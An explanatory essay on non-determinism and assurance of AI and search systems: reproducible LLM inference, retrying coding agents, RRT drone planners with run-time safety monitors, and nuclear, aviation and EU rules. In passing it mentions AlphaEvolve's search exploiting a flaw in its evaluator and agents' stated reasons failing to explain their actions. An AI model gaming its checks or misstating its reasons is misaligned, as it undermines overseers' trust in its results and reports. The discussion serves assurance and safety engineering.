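Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant GPU routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called *batch invariance*. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with one routine improved.

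SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers, soon added a deterministic mode with a smaller slowdown, about 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*. The mode also accepts a separate seed for each request, which makes runs repeatable above temperature 0. This is useful for a model like DeepSWE-preview, which performs much worse at temperature 0. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

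With batch-invariant routines, a single user who needs repeatable output can slow down everyone else in the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which adding one such request to ten ordinary ones cut the server's throughput by 56%. It proposes a method that enforces determinism only for the requests that need it.

In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the batch-invariant routines. They noticed that the normal, faster routines usually give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system, also called CoRun, therefore processes each prompt separately and then generates text in batches of a fixed size, filling any empty places with dummy entries. For a batch of 32 requests, one generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with normal software, 88.4 with batch-invariant routines and 32.6 with CoRun. Zhao and colleagues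 guarantee identical output only on the same hardware and software, with the same number format, so a user who reruns a prompt after the supplier has upgraded its GPUs may get different output.

A "deterministic" mode can also produce results that vary. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) require that two requests with the same model, setup, prompt and random seed get exactly the same scores at every position, down to the last bit. They tested the deterministic modes in two versions each of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used server program. They varied the batch size, how the server split a long prompt, and whether it reused stored results from earlier requests. They also compared the scores a model produced while writing a text with those it produced while reading the same text. With a Llama model, three of the four versions gave matching scores every time, but with a Gemma model,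 all four failed some comparisons in every category.

Qin and colleagues built their own system, Vosti, and proved with verification software that its scheduling, stored results and GPU routines can't change the scores. The proof relies on some unproved parts, including the program that compiles the routines. Vosti passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the normal modes of both programs. Their definition concerns only repeatability, as they point out, so a deterministic system can return the same wrong patch every time.

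### When variation is useful

Variation also helps, because an agent that fails once may succeed on another attempt. Across all 12 configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, allowing five attempts instead of one raised the share of solved problems by up to 24.9 percentage points, a gain that identical attempts could not have produced.

Results in mathematics are similar, though the problems are much harder. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two in the run with a fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts. The total across all attempts shows what the model could sometimes do, but the fixed-budget result is a better guide to what another user would get for the same money. Both counts are too small to give a precise success rate.

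Retrying works well on such problems because a proof can be checked, at least in principle, and the failures thrown away. Software patches are harder to check. DeepSWE-preview reaches 52.9% only if somebody can tell which of the five patches is right. The benchmark's tests do this once the patches are written, but a programmer with a new bug may have no such test.

When tests are imperfect, retrying raises the chance that the programmer accepts a wrong patch. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a correct patch, a 5% chance of producing a wrong one that still passes the tests, and an 85% chance of failing them. If the agent retries until a patch passes, up to a limit of five attempts, the programmer accepts a correct patch 37% of the time and a wrong one 19% of the time. Each retry is another chance to produce a wrong patch that the tests miss, much as AlphaEvolve's search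 found the flaw in its evaluator.

Whether an agent can retry also depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A software-repair agent can start each attempt from a fresh copy of the code, so a failure wastes only time and computing. An agent that issues refunds can't make five attempts with the same customer and keep the best one. Milletarì and Kundu add that even harmless retries can be undesirable when each one takes a long time.

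Training can reduce the need for retries. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after additional reinforcement learning on 507 business tasks. The average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4% in the banking tasks and also rose in the other four areas. But when each version had five attempts, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it had almost disappeared. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

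The case for variation is strongest when an agent is searching for an answer and there is a reliable way to check what it finds. It is much weaker when the agent's first action is the one that counts. A team using a repair agent can let its attempts vary and still check the patches and record each run in enough detail to examine it later.

### What replaying a run can explain

An engineer who wants to *replay* a run can either run the agent again under the same conditions or play back a recording. Running it again works only if the model's output is repeatable and everything else the agent interacts with stays the same. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed can't keep a web page unchanged or prevent a service from timing out. A recording avoids these problems by using stored results in place of the live tools. A complete recording must include the exact text the model received at each step,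 what it wrote, the command the scaffold extracted from it, the command's result, and any retries or blocked actions.

Such a record fully documents the process. Like a fixed seed, it lets an engineer test a repair against a past failure, but it doesn't show how often that failure would happen again.

A replay also doesn't show which steps mattered. In the Django case, the runs first differed in wording, with "search" in one and "check" in the other, but this may have been only the earliest visible sign of the split. The decision to search one file instead of the whole directory looks more important.

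An engineer could test this by restarting the run many times from each point. If 100 continuations from "search" succeed as often as 100 from "check", the choice of word made no difference on average, and the failure came from something later. If the success rates differ only after the command that searches a single file, that command is the better explanation. Like the comparison between rosters with and without a Saturday off, this test needs enough runs to rule out luck.

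### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to offer an explanation without extra work. This reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next tokens, so a written plan can influence what the model does next.

The Django case shows how incomplete such an account can be. For the first 93 tokens, both runs gave the same description of the task and the same plan for finding the class, but one then failed and the other succeeded. The shared reasoning can't explain the difference, and neither can the sentences that followed, because neither run gave a reason for preferring "search" to "check". Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the split to non-determinism in how the system ran, which the model has no access to when it describes its reasons. The researchers picked this single pair of runs as an illustration,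 so it can't show how often stated reasons mislead.

Hydari and Iqbal point out that a language model generates a reasoning trace token by token, like any other text. An agent can therefore give different reasons in two runs without having weighed different options, and if it mentions only one option, it has not necessarily rejected the others. Some systems do generate and compare several candidates, but a separate program normally organises this, and the comparison would appear in its records.

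An engineer can test whether a stated reason matters by changing it, as with the plans inside the Sokoban network. If the agent writes that it will edit a certain file because the file's name appears in an error message, the engineer can replace that name in the message and see whether the agent edits a different file. If it still edits the original file, the stated reason did not determine the choice. The engineer can also change the written reason and leave the message alone, to test whether the agent acts on what it wrote.

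A reviewer who has to approve a patch often doesn't need to know how the agent arrived at it. Suppose the agent explains that the program crashes because a list is empty and that the patch adds a check for this. The reviewer can run the program with an empty list before and after the change. If it crashes before and works after, the explanation is correct on that point. An agent's account of its own thinking is much harder to test, so a reviewer should ask it for claims about the code.

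## A drone route planner with a separate safety check

A drone in flight may need a new route within seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check each route by hand, so the aircraft has to be safe whatever route the planner returns. In January 2025 the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York published a white paper on *guardrails*, controls that surround an AI system and limit the harm it can do. For a drone, the safety argument would rest on conventional controls around the planner, not on the planner itself. The planner can then be non-deterministic and hard to explain without weakening the safety argument, as long as the controls work for every route it might produce.

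### How a random tree finds a route

Suppose a delivery drone plans its routes with a *rapidly exploring random tree* (RRT), a common search method in robotics. *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (Karaman and Frazzoli, 2011) breaks the method into a few operations. The program picks a random point in the open space and finds the nearest point already in the tree. It then extends a branch from that nearest point towards the random one, up to a maximum length. If the branch would hit an obstacle, the program discards it. Otherwise, the program adds it to the tree. In the original version, the program repeats these steps until a branch reaches the goal.

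For example, the drone starts at (0, 0) and each branch can be at most 10 metres long. The first random point is (60, 80), which is 100 metres away, so the program adds a branch that goes a tenth of the way, to (6, 8). The next random point is (30, 8). It is closer to (6, 8) than to the start, so the new branch runs from (6, 8) to (16, 8). The third point is (40, 8), and a branch towards it from (16, 8) would end at (26, 8). A wall crosses that line at (20, 8), so the program rejects the branch and draws another point.

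The tree spreads quickly because random points fall most often in large areas it has not yet reached. The program needs only a routine that tests whether a line hits an obstacle, not a full description of the open space.

With different random seeds, the planner can produce routes on opposite sides of a hospital. As with the staff roster, the search record shows how the planner found each route but gives no reason to prefer it.

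### Guarantees without a deadline

A *complete* planner always finishes, and either finds a route or correctly reports that none exists. Such planners exist but are too slow for most practical uses. Even a basic version of the general problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

RRT has a weaker property, *probabilistic completeness*. If a route exists that stays at least some fixed distance, however small, from every obstacle, the probability that the program has found one tends to 1 as it draws more samples. For a large enough number of samples *n*, the probability of failure is below e^(−*an*), where *a* is a positive number that depends on the obstacles and the goal.

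Suppose the only route goes through a narrow gap, and each sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking the tree through it. After 10,000 samples, 37% of runs still haven't got through, and after 30,000 samples, 5% haven't. A drone with time for only 10,000 samples therefore fails more than a third of the time, even though the theorem is true. In a new place, the operator doesn't know how narrow the gaps are, so can't calculate how long to wait. If there is no route, the search continues. As with the genetic algorithm and the impossible roster, a run that ends without an answer doesn't show that none exists.

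Probabilistic completeness also concerns only whether the program finds a route, not the route's length. Karaman and Frazzoli proved that, with probability 1, the best route in an RRT does not converge to the shortest possible route, however long the program runs. Each new point joins the tree at the nearest existing point, even if another point nearby has a much shorter path back to the start. The program never revises a connection, so extra samples add branches to a roundabout route without straightening it.

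Their improved method, RRT*, makes two changes to RRT. Suppose a new point is close to three points already in the tree. P is 4 metres away and 30 metres from the start along the tree, Q is 6 metres away and 22 from the start, and R is 5 metres away and 36 from the start. RRT would connect the new point to P because P is nearest, which puts it 34 metres from the start. RRT* connects it to Q because that gives the shortest route from the start, 28 metres. It then checks whether going through the new point would shorten the route to any of its neighbours. The route to R would now be 28 + 5 = 33 metres instead of 36, so RRT* deletes R's old connection and joins R to the new point.

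Karaman and Frazzoli proved that the best route in RRT* almost surely converges to the shortest one, and that RRT* takes longer to run than RRT only by a constant factor. They ran both methods 500 times with 20,000 samples each. In an empty square, the average RRT route was about 1.4 times as long as the shortest, while the RRT* routes converged on the shortest. Among obstacles, the average RRT route was about 1.5 times as long as the shortest. There were two ways around the obstacles to the goal, and RRT often found the worse one first, which gave routes about twice as long as necessary. An operator can run RRT several times and keep the shortest route, but this doesn't guarantee a route close to the optimum.

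RRT* doesn't solve the deadline problem either. The shortest route usually touches the corners of obstacles, and a random point has zero probability of landing exactly on that route, so RRT* never finds the exact optimum in a finite number of samples. The theorem also gives no time by which the RRT* route will be within, say, 5% of the shortest. Hajek's theorem about simulated annealing has the same weakness.

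After an engine failure in cruise flight, a Cessna 182 takes about three seconds to stabilise its pitch, and *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) sets this as the time limit for planning an emergency landing. Its planner searches without a random tree, but still took about 2.9 seconds on average when it also had to avoid risky airspace. That average is so close to the limit that many individual runs could miss it. The paper suggests computing landing paths for a range of situations before the flight, so the aircraft only has to look one up.

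### What a clean test record can support

Since theory doesn't limit how long the planner may take, a developer might measure how often it fails. Suppose a failure means returning no acceptable route within two seconds, and the planner has had no failures in *n* independent runs on representative flights. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is therefore about 3/*n*, and a bound of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

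A good planner can miss this standard by bad luck. A planner that fails on average once in 10,000 runs has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. After one failure the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000. If the developer repairs the fault, the result is a new program, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

The rule becomes impractical well before it reaches aviation's lowest failure rates. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), traditional safety engineering for computer-controlled systems typically aims for less than one failure in a billion demands. Supporting that by testing alone would take three billion runs without a failure. If the target is one failure in a billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 drones would have to fly day and night for about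 340 years without a failure. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar one the same year.

If each planning run takes a second, 1,000 processors could finish three billion simulated runs in about five weeks, but the result would apply only to the simulated world. To apply it to real flights, the developer would have to show that the simulator almost never leaves out a dangerous situation, and showing this with real flights would require testing at the same impossible scale. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that testing has to be combined with a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. An RRT program is short enough for an engineer to understand, but understanding it isn't enough to predict how often it will miss its deadline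 in an unfamiliar city.

As with the coding agents, the runs also have to cover different situations. Suppose the planner always fails on 2% of maps, regardless of the seed, and never fails on the rest. A tester who tries 3,000 seeds on one map has a 98% chance of seeing no failures. The bound of 1 in 1,000 would then be correct for that map but too low by a factor of 20 for maps in general. Testing 150 different maps once each would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. For a claim about future flights, *n* has to be the number of independent scenarios tested.

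### Testing without knowing the right answer

A tester can easily recognise a collision, but the shortest route across a complicated map may be unknown. *Metamorphic testing* can find faults without that knowledge by comparing the program's outputs for related inputs. For example, a tester can flip a map from left to right, along with the random points that the planner draws. The planner should then return a mirror image of its original route, apart from rounding. If the original route is 14 km long and the new one is 17 km, the program has a fault, perhaps in how it tests one side of a building for collisions.

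A tester who can't control the random points can instead run the planner several hundred times on each map and compare the spread of route lengths.

The expected relation has to be true of the planner's method, not just of the ideal answer. Adding an exclusion zone can't shorten the shortest route, but it can shorten the average route a planner finds. Suppose an RRT planner takes a 10 km way round a hill in 40% of runs and a 20 km way in the other 60%, for an average of 16 km. An exclusion zone that blocks the longer way reduces the average to 10 km, even though the program has no fault. Passing a metamorphic test is also only partial evidence of correctness, since a planner that ignored every building could pass the mirror test.

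### How the monitor works

A *run-time monitor* is a separate, simpler component that checks each output while the system is running and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. The delivery drone's monitor receives every proposed route as a list of straight legs. It measures the distance from each leg to each mapped building and rejects the route if any distance is under 20 metres or any leg enters an exclusion zone. It then multiplies the route's length by the worst-case energy use per kilometre to check that enough battery will remain in reserve. If the battery is at 80% and the drone may use 5% per kilometre, a 12 km route leaves 20%, which just meets a 20% reserve. With another seed, the planner might produce a 14 km route, which the monitor would reject because it would leave only 10%.

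These checks use only geometry and arithmetic, and they would work equally well on a route from a neural network. Engineers can check the route against these particular requirements without knowing how it was found, as with the colouring of the first 7,824 numbers. They can therefore concentrate on verifying the monitor and what happens after a rejection, instead of the search.

If the monitor rejects a route and there is no time to request another, the drone switches to a simple fallback, such as hovering and then landing at a site that the operator has already surveyed. This is an example of the *Simplex architecture*, which combines an unverified main controller, a verified fallback and a switch between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a predefined manoeuvre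 in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

The monitor has to repeat its checks in flight, because the drone may drift from its approved route or use more energy than planned. It also has to switch early enough for the fallback to work. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitor that switches if any action by the main controller could make the drone unsafe within two checking intervals. One interval may pass before the next check, and the fallback needs the other to take control. For the battery, suppose landing takes at most 10% of the charge and the drone can use at most 2% in two intervals. The monitor then triggers a landing when the charge falls below 12%. Longer intervals need wider margins, so the drone spends more time under the slower fallback controller.

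The fallback must also be available when the drone switches to it. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) handles this by joining each proposed path to a backup. The drone follows the planner's path until a set time, then switches to a backup controller that can keep it in a safe region indefinitely. As long as the monitor approves only combinations that are safe from beginning to end, the drone always has a safe path to follow if the next proposal fails.

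Engineers usually prove in advance that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally give unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevent collisions.

Some of this technology has been tested in flight. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of a run-time safety filter on a modified F-16 in September 2024. The filter completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately challenged the safety limits. Even if the trials had been independent and representative, 14 successes would allow a failure rate of up to 19%, so confidence that the filter works beyond those tests has to come mainly from the mathematics behind it.

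### What the monitor can miss

A monitor enforces only the rules it has, so if the delivery drone's monitor checks buildings but not power lines, it will approve a route through a power line. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) proposes a broader set of rules that also covers terrain, the boundaries of the work area and the distance between drones. A planner that looks for short routes makes any omission more dangerous. If the map leaves out one corner of an exclusion zone and the shortest route crosses that corner, RRT* will tend towards that route, much as AlphaEvolve's search found the gaps in its evaluators.

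Even with a complete set of rules, the monitor can approve an unsafe route if its data is wrong. Suppose the planner proposes an unsafe route once in 1,000 flights and the monitor misses one unsafe route in 10,000. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected unsafe route in 10 million flights, but this is correct only if the two failures are independent. If both programs use a map that lacks a new crane, the planner may send the drone through the crane, and the monitor will approve the route every time. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* includes a rule to reject or restrict manoeuvres when confidence in the drone's position or the terrain model is low. This helps when a sensor reports its own uncertainty, but not when it gives a wrong reading with high confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a monitor often needs AI itself to perceive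 its surroundings, for example to recognise other vehicles on a road.

There may also be no safe fallback left by the time the monitor acts. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) simulates a drone that loses its vision sensor. In one scenario, the drone cannot stay within its permitted area using its remaining measurements, so the fallback is to land. The planner must therefore change the drone's normal path in advance to keep a landing possible.

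Frequent interventions can prevent the drone from completing its mission. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) measures how often safety overrides stop an otherwise successful flight from reaching its destination. With one type of override, the rate was about 47% for a standard learned controller and between 24% and 38% for controllers designed to cope with interruptions. A monitor can also improve performance. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned drone controller completed one difficult mission in 7 of 36 attempts without a safety shield and 20 of 36 with it. Repeating the tests gave 6 and 19, so the improvement did not come from one lucky set of runs.

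Finally, the monitor doesn't measure how good a route is. An RRT route twice as long as necessary will pass if the battery can cover it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier monitors mostly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, and it adds checks on whether a command leaves enough of the budget to finish the mission. These checks still don't show whether a better route exists. As with the tour of Sweden, the system could report a lower bound, which here is the straight-line distance. If the drone flies 11 km to a place 10 km away, the route is at most 10% longer than the shortest one. If it flies 20 km, the operator can't tell from this comparison whether the planner chose a poor route or the obstacles ruled out a shorter one.

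### A monitored planner in 104 hours of simulated flight

Desai and colleagues tested a complete monitored system on a simulated drone that patrolled a city. The system used an RRT* planner from a public software library, and the researchers added bugs to the planner so that some of its routes ran into obstacles. One monitor checked the planner's routes, another the battery, and a third the low-level controller that flew the drone along the route.

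The safety check slowed the drone moderately. On a short test course, the fast but unsafe flight controller took 10 seconds on average, the safe controller took 24 seconds, and the monitored combination of the two took 14.

The drone then visited randomly chosen points for 104 hours, flying about 1,500 km. The main controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. A safe controller took over and avoided a possible failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had signaled the switch, but the operating system did not run the safe controller in time.

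The drone crashed about once every three hours, so it is hard to accept Desai and colleagues' claim that these results show safety without a large loss of performance. If the 109 successful interventions don't include the crashes, as their description suggests, the fallback came too late in about 24% of emergencies. Their safety proof assumes that each program runs on schedule, but the ordinary operating system used in the tests did not ensure this. They believe a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, could prevent such crashes, but they don't report testing one.

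The figures cover the whole system, so we can't tell from them how many interventions were due to the planner's bugs. The tests were also easier than real flights in some ways, because the obstacles never moved, the software knew where they all were, and there was no wind. Even if a better operating system had prevented every crash, 104 hours without one would only show that the crash rate was probably below about one per 35 hours of flight.

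## What nuclear, aviation and European Union rules ask for

A monitor can keep a drone safe whatever route its planner returns, but someone still has to persuade a regulator of that. The UK's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to study how nuclear sites could use AI. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (March 2026) concludes, much as the drone designers did, that the safety argument has to rest on the system around the AI components, because nobody can show that most of them are reliable enough. The report is advice to the regulator, not regulation.

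### Why reliability claims fail for the component

UK nuclear operators justify a computer-based system in two parts. They show that its developers followed good practice from specification to commissioning, and independent assessors then test and analyse the finished system. Adelard argues that an AI component weakens both parts.

Good practice assumes a specification that covers every possible input. If developers could write one, they could probably write conventional software to meet it. A network that detects people in camera images has a one-sentence requirement and a large set of labelled images, and its behaviour comes mostly from the images. In complex optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, nobody may know the correct output. When a tester finds an error, engineers can't trace it to a design decision. Retraining the network to remove the error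 also changes the outputs for other inputs, so engineers have to repeat all the tests.

Independent testing is harder for a trained network than for conventional code. Suppose a controller should open a valve above 300°C. With conventional code, tests at 299, 300 and 301°C show that the threshold is right, and an inspector can read the code to confirm that the valve also opens at 350°C. A trained network might respond correctly at 340°C and 360°C but not at 350°C, and nobody can rule this out by reading its weights.

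Adelard concludes that an AI component can't currently achieve the reliability of conventional software, except in the simplest applications. The argument is mainly about machine learning, which Adelard expects to underlie most AI in the nuclear industry. It applies less to a search program that people wrote, because an engineer can trace a route planner's collision test to a requirement and check it. However, "find a good route" is as vague a requirement as "find the people in this image".

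### What the rest of the system has to do

UK nuclear operators must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". Adelard suggests that an operator could meet this standard by arguing that no output of the AI can cause harm, that other parts of the system would prevent the harm, or that the AI removes larger risks than it introduces. For example, a robot that sometimes gets stuck might be justified if it saves workers from entering a radioactive area. One system may need different arguments for different hazards.

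An argument that relies on monitors depends on what they check. Some check that the inputs resemble those the AI was built for, but Adelard advises against relying heavily on automatic detection of unfamiliar data. Others check the AI's internal state, including any confidence score it produces. Adelard warns against treating such scores as probabilities. KataGo, for example, estimated its chance of winning at above 99% in games it was about to lose. A monitor can also check the outputs, as the drone's did. Tighter limits make this easier but remove some of the benefit of using AI.

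A monitor or an operator may also stop a good plan because it looks wrong. Adelard notes that the first steps of an optimal plan may be so unconventional that nobody can distinguish them from a failure. Move 37 looked strange to professional commentators, and the Sokoban network's early circles looked like a fault. A control room operator has less time than a Go commentator to work out whether a strange step is a failure.

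The difficulty is smaller when people can check a result before using it. Adelard gives the examples of modelling an AI-generated design and testing a planned sequence of actions in a simulation of the plant. A high failure rate may then be acceptable, because the search needs to produce only one good design. For example, few of FunSearch's runs found its record cap set. Adelard's phrase "one optimal design" is too strong, because ranking the designs that a search has produced doesn't rule out a better one.

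Human supervision also requires that operators can recognise when to intervene and have time to reach a safe state. Adelard warns that organisations may add a person to the loop mainly to take the blame for failures that the person could not have spotted. It expects operators to be able, in a sense, to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. For a roster of 141 people, a manager could check the rules and recalculate the cost this way, but could not search for the best roster. Adelard also wants software that keeps logs and lets users trace a result to its data and return to a trusted state.

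Adelard says that current AI can't meaningfully explain why it produced an output, except for simple models such as decision trees. That understates what researchers have achieved with the Sokoban network. They explained why it failed in long corridors and partly fixed the problem. But their work took years on a very small network, so this kind of analysis would not help an operator who has to decide within minutes whether to trust a recommendation.

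### Why optimisation suits bounded outputs

Adelard considers limits on outputs particularly suitable for optimisation. Its examples include reducing temperature variation while a plant changes state and planning a robot's movements to reduce mechanical stress. If every permitted setting is safe, a poor choice affects only performance, so the safety argument doesn't depend on how the search chose a setting, as with the drone's routes.

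The limits have to cover combinations of settings. Suppose a search can set each of two coolant valves anywhere from 40% to 80% open, and the plant needs the two percentages to add up to at least 100%. Limits on each valve alone would allow both to be at 40%, a total of only 80%, so a separate program must also check the total.

Variation between runs can create a hazard even if every setting is safe. Valve settings of 45% and 60% might get the same score as 60% and 45%, so a search that runs every minute could keep switching between them and wear out the valves. The operator could limit how fast the valves move, or set the search to keep the current setting unless a new one is clearly better.

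An operator who keeps an AI within safe limits still needs evidence that it does better than a conventional controller. Adelard points out that a random number generator would be just as safe within the same limits. For a non-deterministic search, getting that evidence means comparing many runs.

### Whether the same input gives the same output

Adelard suggests using AI to independently check operators' decisions. In support, it states that AI components, like any software, "will consistently provide the same output when provided with the same input". In Thinking Machines Lab's tests, a language model's answers to the same prompt varied even at temperature 0, so the claim does not hold in general.

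The claim is true of a fixed network that runs alone on the same hardware and software, does its arithmetic in the same order and makes no random choices. For many other systems, it is true only if "input" includes things that an operator typing a question into a shared service can't control.

If an AI check flags a particular mistake in 70% of identical cases, a tester who tries the case once will record either a success or a failure, and either record would be misleading. Even a repeatable component may behave inconsistently in a plant, because two sensor readings are rarely identical. Adelard warns that sensitivity to noise can make an AI controller's output oscillate when the signal is otherwise constant.

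The error only slightly weakens Adelard's main argument, since output limits and monitors don't depend on repeatability. But a safety case that repeats the claim should state the conditions under which it holds.

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body for engineers, says in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that safety arguments have traditionally depended on proving that a system operates deterministically and that it operates safely across all its functions. The IET counts genetic algorithms as AI and says that AI needs alternative arguments because its methods differ so much from those that safety standards recommend.

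A fixed seed would make a genetic algorithm deterministic but would leave the rest of the traditional argument unproved. If one employee's availability changes, the same seed may lead to a completely different roster, so testing the first roster provides little evidence about the second. The IET also says that people must understand a system's behaviour well enough to have confidence in its output. For a genetic algorithm, that could mean understanding how results vary across many runs, why a particular output is acceptable, or both. A manager may be able to check one roster thoroughly without knowing how often the program produces bad ones, and that frequency matters if the program will publish next month's roster automatically.

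The IET's guidance is voluntary and supplements standards such as IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. The IET warns that following the guidance alone may not be enough to comply with the law.

### What aviation expects of ordinary software

Conventional aviation standards require developers to trace source code to requirements and to test every requirement. Suppose a drone's monitor must reject any route that passes less than 20 metres from a building. A reviewer can find the line of code that makes the comparison, and a tester can try distances of 19.9, 20.0 and 20.1 metres and expect the same result for each distance every time. The standards grade software from Level E, where a failure would have no effect on safety, to Level A, where it could be catastrophic, and they require stricter evidence towards Level A.

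A random tree planner could meet much of this standard, since people wrote its code and a fixed seed makes its tests repeatable. The difficulty is writing a requirement it can satisfy. The planner cannot guarantee that it will find a route within two seconds whenever one exists. It can meet a requirement to either return a route that passes the monitor or report that none was found within two seconds, because it can stop searching at the deadline. This requirement supports a safety argument only if the drone has a safe fallback for when the planner finds nothing.

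*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by a joint working group of the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that people can't directly understand a trained model's design or trace its details to the aircraft's requirements. The group formed in 2019 and set out its concerns in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). It has since been writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems.

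### The draft standard for machine learning

According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue of the new standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes any use that would need more assurance than Level C, where a failure could have "major" but not hazardous or catastrophic effects. AlphaZero and the Sokoban network would be out of scope because they were trained by reinforcement learning. Their presentation doesn't discuss genetic algorithms or random tree planners, which presumably still count as ordinary software unless they contain a trained model.

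The draft relies heavily on measured performance for models within its scope. The presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A developer would therefore set a limit on errors, justify the data and show that the model stays within the limit.

The restriction to Level C makes this more plausible. A common guideline for large aeroplanes allows a failure with major effects at most once every 100,000 flight hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, a tiny fraction of the testing needed to support the limit for catastrophic failures. Aviation standards don't assign failure rates to software itself, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. Good average performance can still hide a systematic weakness, as KataGo's defeats showed, so "synonymous" is too strong even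 at Level C.

The standard was still a draft in August 2025, and the first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE scheduled a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026, but warned that the dates could change. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives June 2027 as the target for a study of what reinforcement learning would require. After publication, the aviation authorities would still have to recognise the standard before it became an accepted way to comply.

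In its non-binding AI roadmap of July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. In its concept paper of March 2024, also non-binding, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) puts more weight on explanation, both for the people who use a system in flight and for the engineers and investigators who examine it later.

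### When non-determinism is a red herring

According to SAE International and EUROCAE, a deployed machine-learning model is software, and it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. On this view, concerns about non-determinism are misplaced. Training may be random, but the developer trains the model on the ground, chooses one version and freezes it. Assessors test that version, and every aircraft carries it.

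This is right for a frozen network that performs a fixed calculation on deterministic hardware. The training seed then matters only if someone retrains the model, which gives the assessors a new model to test. It is also right for a genetic algorithm that designs a wing before the aircraft flies, because engineers can assess the finished wing.

The argument fails when the search itself runs after deployment. A planner that draws new random points, a tree search that several processors share, and a language model on a busy server can all give different results for the same input, even though their code and weights are frozen.

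Repeatability also does not guarantee similar outputs for slightly different inputs. A frozen network may recognise a runway in one video frame and miss it in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. To a pilot, this looks much like non-determinism, but a test that only replays the first frame would not reveal it.

### How the EU's definition of AI treats search

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on a search program only if the program meets the Act's definition of AI. Search programs would usually have met the definition in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which was based partly on a list of techniques. *More Than Meets the AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2021) quotes the relevant entry, which includes "search and optimization methods". The genetic algorithm for rosters and the random tree planner would both have qualified.

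The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, dropped the list. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, an introductory passage, names machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as techniques that enable this inference. The recital excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people.

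The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) brought search back by listing "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches, but they also exclude many search programs. The Commission approved the guidelines in draft on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

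One exclusion covers systems that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods. It can apply even if machine learning supplies the approximations, heuristics or search strategies. The European Commission gives the example of a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth, and performs similarly to established methods. Many years of use are a sign that a method falls under this exclusion.

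Another exclusion covers classical heuristics, which find approximate solutions with predefined rules, including trial and error, instead of learning from data. The example given is a chess program that uses minimax, a search that assumes each player will choose the best available reply, and scores positions with a hand-written rule. Stockfish 8 fits this description. AlphaZero also searches a tree, but it learned how to evaluate positions, so it would probably count as AI.

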